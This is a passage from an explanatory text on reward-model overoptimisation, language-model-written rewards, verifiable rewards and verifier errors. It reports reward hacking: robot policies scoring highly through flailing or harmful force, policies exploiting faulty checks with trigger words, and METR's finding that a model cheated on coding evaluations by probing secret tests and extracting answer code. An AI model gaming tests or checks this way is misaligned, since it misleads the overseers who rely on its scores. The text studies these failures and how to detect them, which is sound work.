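Another option is to fit several reward models to different random samples of the comparisons and combine their scores. If the errors in the 1,000-route example were independent across five models, averaging the estimates would cut their standard deviation from 2 to about 0.9. The lowest average would then be about 17 instead of 13.5, closer to the true cost of 20.

McKinney and colleagues tested this in a grid world with two rooms, where an agent received reward for staying in the inside room. The first policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the other one, and a single reward model sometimes scored places there very highly. Some new policies trained on that reward did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost nothing. With the average of five reward models, every new policy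 did at least as well as the first. The ensemble made almost no difference to the first policy, so testing only that policy would not have shown the benefit.

A team can also use an ensemble to approximate Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method with neural networks, either by taking the lowest score in the ensemble or by subtracting a penalty when the scores disagree.

Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles or pessimism reduced overoptimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. The models in an ensemble can share an error because they learn from the same data. All five models in an ensemble might confuse the cart's vibration with lawn, for example, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look certain. A five-member ensemble needs no extra labels, but it takes roughly five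 times as much computation to fit and evaluate as one model of the same size.

### Fresh labels and their recurring cost

New comparisons of the policy's current answers, the usual remedy when labels age, can also reduce overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If a team divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds and fits a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

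β × d × log k

The following table assumes that β × d is 1 and that each round needs 10,000 usable comparisons at $2.28 each.

| Rounds | Increase in gold score | Total cost of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $22,800 |
| 2 | 0.69 | $45,600 |
| 4 | 1.39 | $91,200 |
| 8 | 2.08 | $182,400 |
| 16 | 2.77 | $364,800 |

Every doubling of the cost brings the same improvement. This is a calculation, not a measurement. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Adding rounds also doesn't recover the gain lost to ordinary random error, which the formula includes in α.

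Adapting the reward model without asking people for new judgments would be cheaper. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's hidden states (its internal activations while processing an answer) into the reward model, so that the reward model can adjust as the policy changes. These states may help detect that the policy has started to exploit the reward, but they contain no new information about what people want.

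Fresh labels also can't correct a mistake that the labellers keep making, such as overlooking a wrong dose in a well-formatted answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that when language models supply the labels, the policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

A team that relies on fresh labels has to pay for them for as long as it trains the policy. If the team can't use the final reward model to train the next policy from scratch, it will have to start collecting labels again.

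## Rewards written by language models and rewards computed by automatic checks

Automating the scoring lets a team use far less human data and avoid most of the cost of new labels. A language model can write and revise the reward function as a program, or, for tasks with a checkable result, a program can score each answer directly. Someone still has to define success, though, and a model can learn to exploit a mistake in that definition just as it can exploit one in a learned reward model.

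### Reward code from a language model

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the designer's tuning loop to a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes each round:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
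3. The system scores every policy on the task itself, for example by how often it succeeds, and keeps the reward function that produced the best policy.
4. The language model sees how each component of that reward changed during training and writes revised versions for the next round.

In one run, the language model wrote eight reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. The policy trained on the best function succeeded 89 per cent of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. The next round started from the best function, which had separate components for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred.

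Somebody has to write the measure of success that step 3 needs. If the cart's owner measured only the number of parcels delivered, route C would score as well as route A, and nothing in the loop would raise the penalty for close passes.

Eureka needs no human labels and much less expert time, because nobody has to write or tune the reward formula. It needs more practice and computation, because it trains a batch of policies where a person would train one. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a typical search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 93 searches took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly 24 each.

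### Six methods under the same conditions

Many variants of Eureka have appeared since 2023, usually tested on different tasks with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD to compare them fairly. It tests six published methods on simulated-robot tasks from four suites, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. All but one method had nearly the same training budget.

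REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards instead of a single winner, did best on every suite except HumanoidBench. None of the other five consistently beat the rest. The researchers also switched 30 design choices on one at a time, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward by the point in training where the policy's return under that reward was highest
- giving the language model a summary of the results
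- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model its last four turns

Later rounds brought diminishing returns. According to the paper, this is probably because most of the generated programs are weighted sums, so later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, as the cart's owner did by hand. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, it made little difference whether Eureka generated 16 rewards in a single round or the same total over several. On three harder tasks, a single round did worst, so feedback helped where the first attempts had not already solved the task.

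The researchers also used EPIC, the distance between reward functions described earlier, to compare the generated rewards with the one supplied with each task. On the robot-arm tasks, the average distance rose slightly over five rounds, and it barely correlated with how well the policies performed. Quite different rewards can evidently train equally good policies. The search may also adapt the reward to one learning algorithm, which is the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in hand-tuned rewards. BIRD used the same algorithm and settings throughout each suite, so its results can't rule this out.

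### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, the hand-written reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the videos show robots flailing wildly. The reference reward was partly at fault, since simple scripts the researchers wrote to make the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much. The language model was never given the reference reward, but most of the methods used that reward to choose between candidates on this benchmark, so its flaws influenced the search.

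In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a simulated patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

The only raters were two authors, who knew the purpose of the study. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, so the raters could rarely have disagreed. The ratings are good evidence that these policies behaved badly, but they provide little evidence of how often such failures occur elsewhere.

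### Adding feedback from video

Eureka revises its rewards using numbers alone, so it can't distinguish a robot that pushes a package to its destination from one that throws it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that can interpret images. The system, RDA, splits an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward component for each. After training, it scores each subtask from images of the robot, describes what went wrong, and revises both the subtasks and the code.

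In one example, a humanoid robot was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso instead. RDA detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of whether both hands were touching it, so the robot earned no progress reward for pushing with its torso alone.

Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test and used GPT-4.1 to rate how well the robot followed the instruction. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

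| Tasks | Reward | Followed instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 robot-arm tasks | Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 12 robot-arm tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 robot-arm tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Hand-written | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The scores for following instructions may be too high, because GPT-5 guided RDA's search and GPT-4.1, from the same company, judged the result. In the BIRD tests, RDA's results were less consistent on the patient-care and humanoid tasks. The researchers suggest that images of these tasks leave out necessary information, such as contact force. Their image-reading judge, Claude Opus 5, was also least accurate on the policies with the highest scores, where distinguishing good policies from better ones matters most to the search.

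With RDA, experts don't have to spend time writing a success measure, but somebody still has to describe the intended behaviour. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for the humanoid tasks themselves. The main burden is still computation. On two test tasks, raising the number of candidates per round from one to eight increased the success rate from 0.20 to 1.0, but every candidate requires a full training run.

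### Features from a language model, coefficients from answers

A language model can also design the features and leave the coefficients to comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this in EARS, their method of asking about imagined trajectories:

1. One language model plays the person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might want and which of those things the available observations can measure.
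2. They turn the result into a small set of features, each a short program with a guess at its likely range over a whole trajectory.
3. The system draws random values from those ranges to create imagined trajectories.
4. It picks the pair whose answer is most uncertain, given the answers so far, and asks for a preference.
5. It fits the coefficients to all the answers and repeats steps 3 to 5.

For the cart, the discussion might bring up flower beds, which the owner overlooked. But if the cart has no way to detect flowers, the method can't turn them into a feature.

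Suppose earlier answers have narrowed the penalty b for a close pass to between 1.67 and 5. The next question could compare a ten-minute trip with no close passes and a seven-minute trip with one. The second trip's total penalty exceeds the first's by b − 3, which could be anything from −1.33 to 2, so it is uncertain which trip the owner will prefer. The owner, whose b is 4, picks the ten-minute trip, which raises the lower limit on b to 3.

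This calculation assumes the answers contain no mistakes. When they contain random mistakes, EARS uses the Bradley–Terry model and picks pairs on which several fitted models disagree.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses for a simulated patient with diabetes, and self-driving cars on a highway. Each domain had two hidden objectives. In one set of experiments, a program based on the hidden reward answered the questions, giving 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones. In the other, a language model answered after reading a description of the objective. No people answered questions in either set. The comparison method, direct prompting, gives the same description to a language model and asks it to write the whole reward function.

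With a language model answering the questions, the rewards had these Trajectory Alignment Coefficients on five of the six objectives, where 1 is complete agreement:

| Hidden objective | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: reduce health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: reduce treatment cost and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Lockdown: keep rules strict and steady | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Traffic: go fast | 0.94 | 0.95 |
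| Traffic: balance speed and safe distance | 0.27 | About 0 |

The remaining objective balanced strict lockdown rules against infections, and EARS scored only 0.32 on it even with a much more detailed description. Both objectives with poor results require balancing competing aims, which the coefficients are meant to do. This may be chance, since each result comes from only three runs, but it suggests that a language model's answers don't always give the right trade-off.

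A longer description of the objective didn't reliably help direct prompting either. On the first insulin objective, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with a realistic one and 0.21 with one written from the hidden reward's code.

EARS reduces the expert time spent on features and eliminates practice during reward design, but it still needs comparisons. If a person took 30 seconds for each, 1,000 comparisons would take more than eight hours. The researchers did not train policies on the finished rewards, and that training would require the usual practice and computation.

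### Rewards from automatic checks

When a task has a checkable result, a team may not need a learned reward or a formula. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks a language model's output by comparing its answer with a known one or running its code against tests. The model receives a reward of 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group:

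advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team therefore needs problems of suitable difficulty, as well as correct answers to check the model's answers against.

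One answer key can score any number of attempts, so human data costs much less with automatic checks than with preference comparisons. Automatic checks also require less expert time when suitable problems already exist. The model must still generate many answers, and running programs to test those answers adds to the computation.

Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that exact checks are unavailable for creative writing, open-ended questions and many tasks where a system acts over several steps, because several outcomes may be acceptable.

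Robots can also be trained with automatic checks. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke replace the hand-written reward with two kinds of test. Pass-fail tests define success, and indicative tests measure progress. The system uses the results to compare trajectories and learns a reward from those comparisons, without human labels. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, it matched or outperformed hand-written rewards.

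The cart's owner could require a delivery within 35 minutes, with no lawn and no close passes. On Map 2, route D meets these requirements and route E doesn't. Nobody has to choose a or b, but the owner must choose the limits. On a map where every route that avoids lawn and close passes takes 40 minutes, no route meets the requirements, and the tests give no way to decide how much lawn would be acceptable to save five minutes.

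### Rubrics and the people who write them

For open-ended answers, a team can write a rubric and give each criterion a weight. A language model usually judges whether an answer meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an ordinary verifiable reward as a rubric with one criterion.

In the earlier medical example, annotators overlooked a wrong dose in a well-formatted answer. A rubric could give 5 points for the correct dose, 2 for saying when to see a doctor and 1 for clear formatting, so an answer with the wrong dose would get at most 3 of 8 points. The rubric draws attention to the dose, but whoever writes it must know the right dose and decide how much it matters compared with the other criteria. Choosing criteria and weights is the same kind of work as choosing features and coefficients.

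Specialists do much of the work of writing rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system for complex instructions that bases its rewards on criteria written by experts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers also use expert rubrics to evaluate professional reasoning where mistakes have serious consequences. Generating rubrics automatically saves experts time but can produce worse rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which a policy scored 32.0 on a medical benchmark when trained with rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when trained with rubrics written with them.

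A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. In one experiment, a strong judge applied the rubric's criteria reliably throughout training. But when other language models compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4 per cent of prompts.

Rubrics reduce the human data needed during training, because one rubric can be used to score every answer to a question. Experts still need time to write them, and running a judge model on every answer takes additional computation.

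### How often the checks are wrong

Automatic checks make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, and a *false negative* rejects a correct one. Gupta and Joshi collected these measurements:

| Check | Usual mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a maths answer with a known one | Rejects correct answers | 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct |
| Running tests on code | Accepts wrong code | A known wrong fix could pass in 28.5% of sampled software tasks |
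| Running repair tests written by a language model | Rejects correct code | 61.9% of these tests were defective |
| Asking a language model to judge maths answers | Accepts wrong answers | 33.6% false positives, 16.2% false negatives |
| Asking a weak model to apply a science rubric | Accepts unmet criteria | 19.8% false positives, 4.4% false negatives |

Many false negatives come from formatting, since a simple program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The figure for wrong fixes comes from a deliberate search for code that would fool the tests, so ordinary attempts would wrongly pass less often. Some language-model judges even approve a response that consists only of a colon.

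Programs with honest mistakes can also pass tests. For example, if the task is to find the largest number in a list and all three tests happen to put that number last, a program that always returns the last number will pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied such errors on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. One group of models trained on these tests and another on about 105 extra tests per task.

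Training on the original tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points. For the main model, about half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, and the rest reflected problems with the extra tests. The two groups of models scored only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. The share of wrong programs also didn't grow during training, so the models had apparently not learned to exploit gaps in the tests. These models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models trained for longer might behave differently.

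### Errors that slow learning and errors that take over

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what happens when a check makes random mistakes. They combine the two error rates in one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If a check accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference, called J, is 0.7. In one study's model, training still eliminates wrong answers as long as J is positive, but more slowly than with an error-free check. If J is 0, the reward gives no guidance, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. The study's experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the same boundary at 0.

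Random mistakes in the rewards can do little harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model's score on a maths test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, close to the 75.9 per cent it reached with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong, so the formula is not a reliable guide for every model.

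A mistake is much more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger it. In an experiment with arithmetic problems, the check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for training with a correct check. When the check accepted such answers only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit the mistake. In training with a language-model judge, another policy learned to answer "Thought Process:" 94 per cent of the time, because the judge tended to approve that phrase.

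A low error rate before training is therefore only limited evidence that the rate will stay low. The rate depends on the answers the policy gives, and training changes those answers, much as it pushed the drawer robot towards overrated outcomes.

### When a model games its evaluation

Capable language models can also attack the checks themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person takes on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The test used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

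METR (2026) reported in June that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
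|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust and notes that the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats. METR evaluated the model on these tasks but did not train it on them, so the result doesn't show how the model learned to cheat or what further training would do. But if a team used such tests as a reward without detecting the cheating, a successful exploit would receive the same reward as a legitimate solution.

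### Finding and correcting false positives

A team can find some weak tests before training with little compute. Zhang took 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed a stronger set. These flags predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a correlation of 0.80. The method requires a stronger set of tests, which was already available for these tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable programming tasks for $3.60.

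Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the answers and rewards seen during training, however many there are, are generally not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong. A correct answer and a wrong answer that is accepted both earn 1, so the reward can rise while correctness falls. They propose independently auditing some of the answers for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their experiments, auditing only part of the data reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

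Many trusted checks may be needed when the policy has found an easy way to exploit a faulty one. Gupta and Joshi report that preventing collapse in the arithmetic experiments required a trusted check on every second training step, and that the policy still kept producing answers that the faulty check wrongly accepted. Trusted checks take computation when a program can run them, but checking a medical answer may require a doctor.
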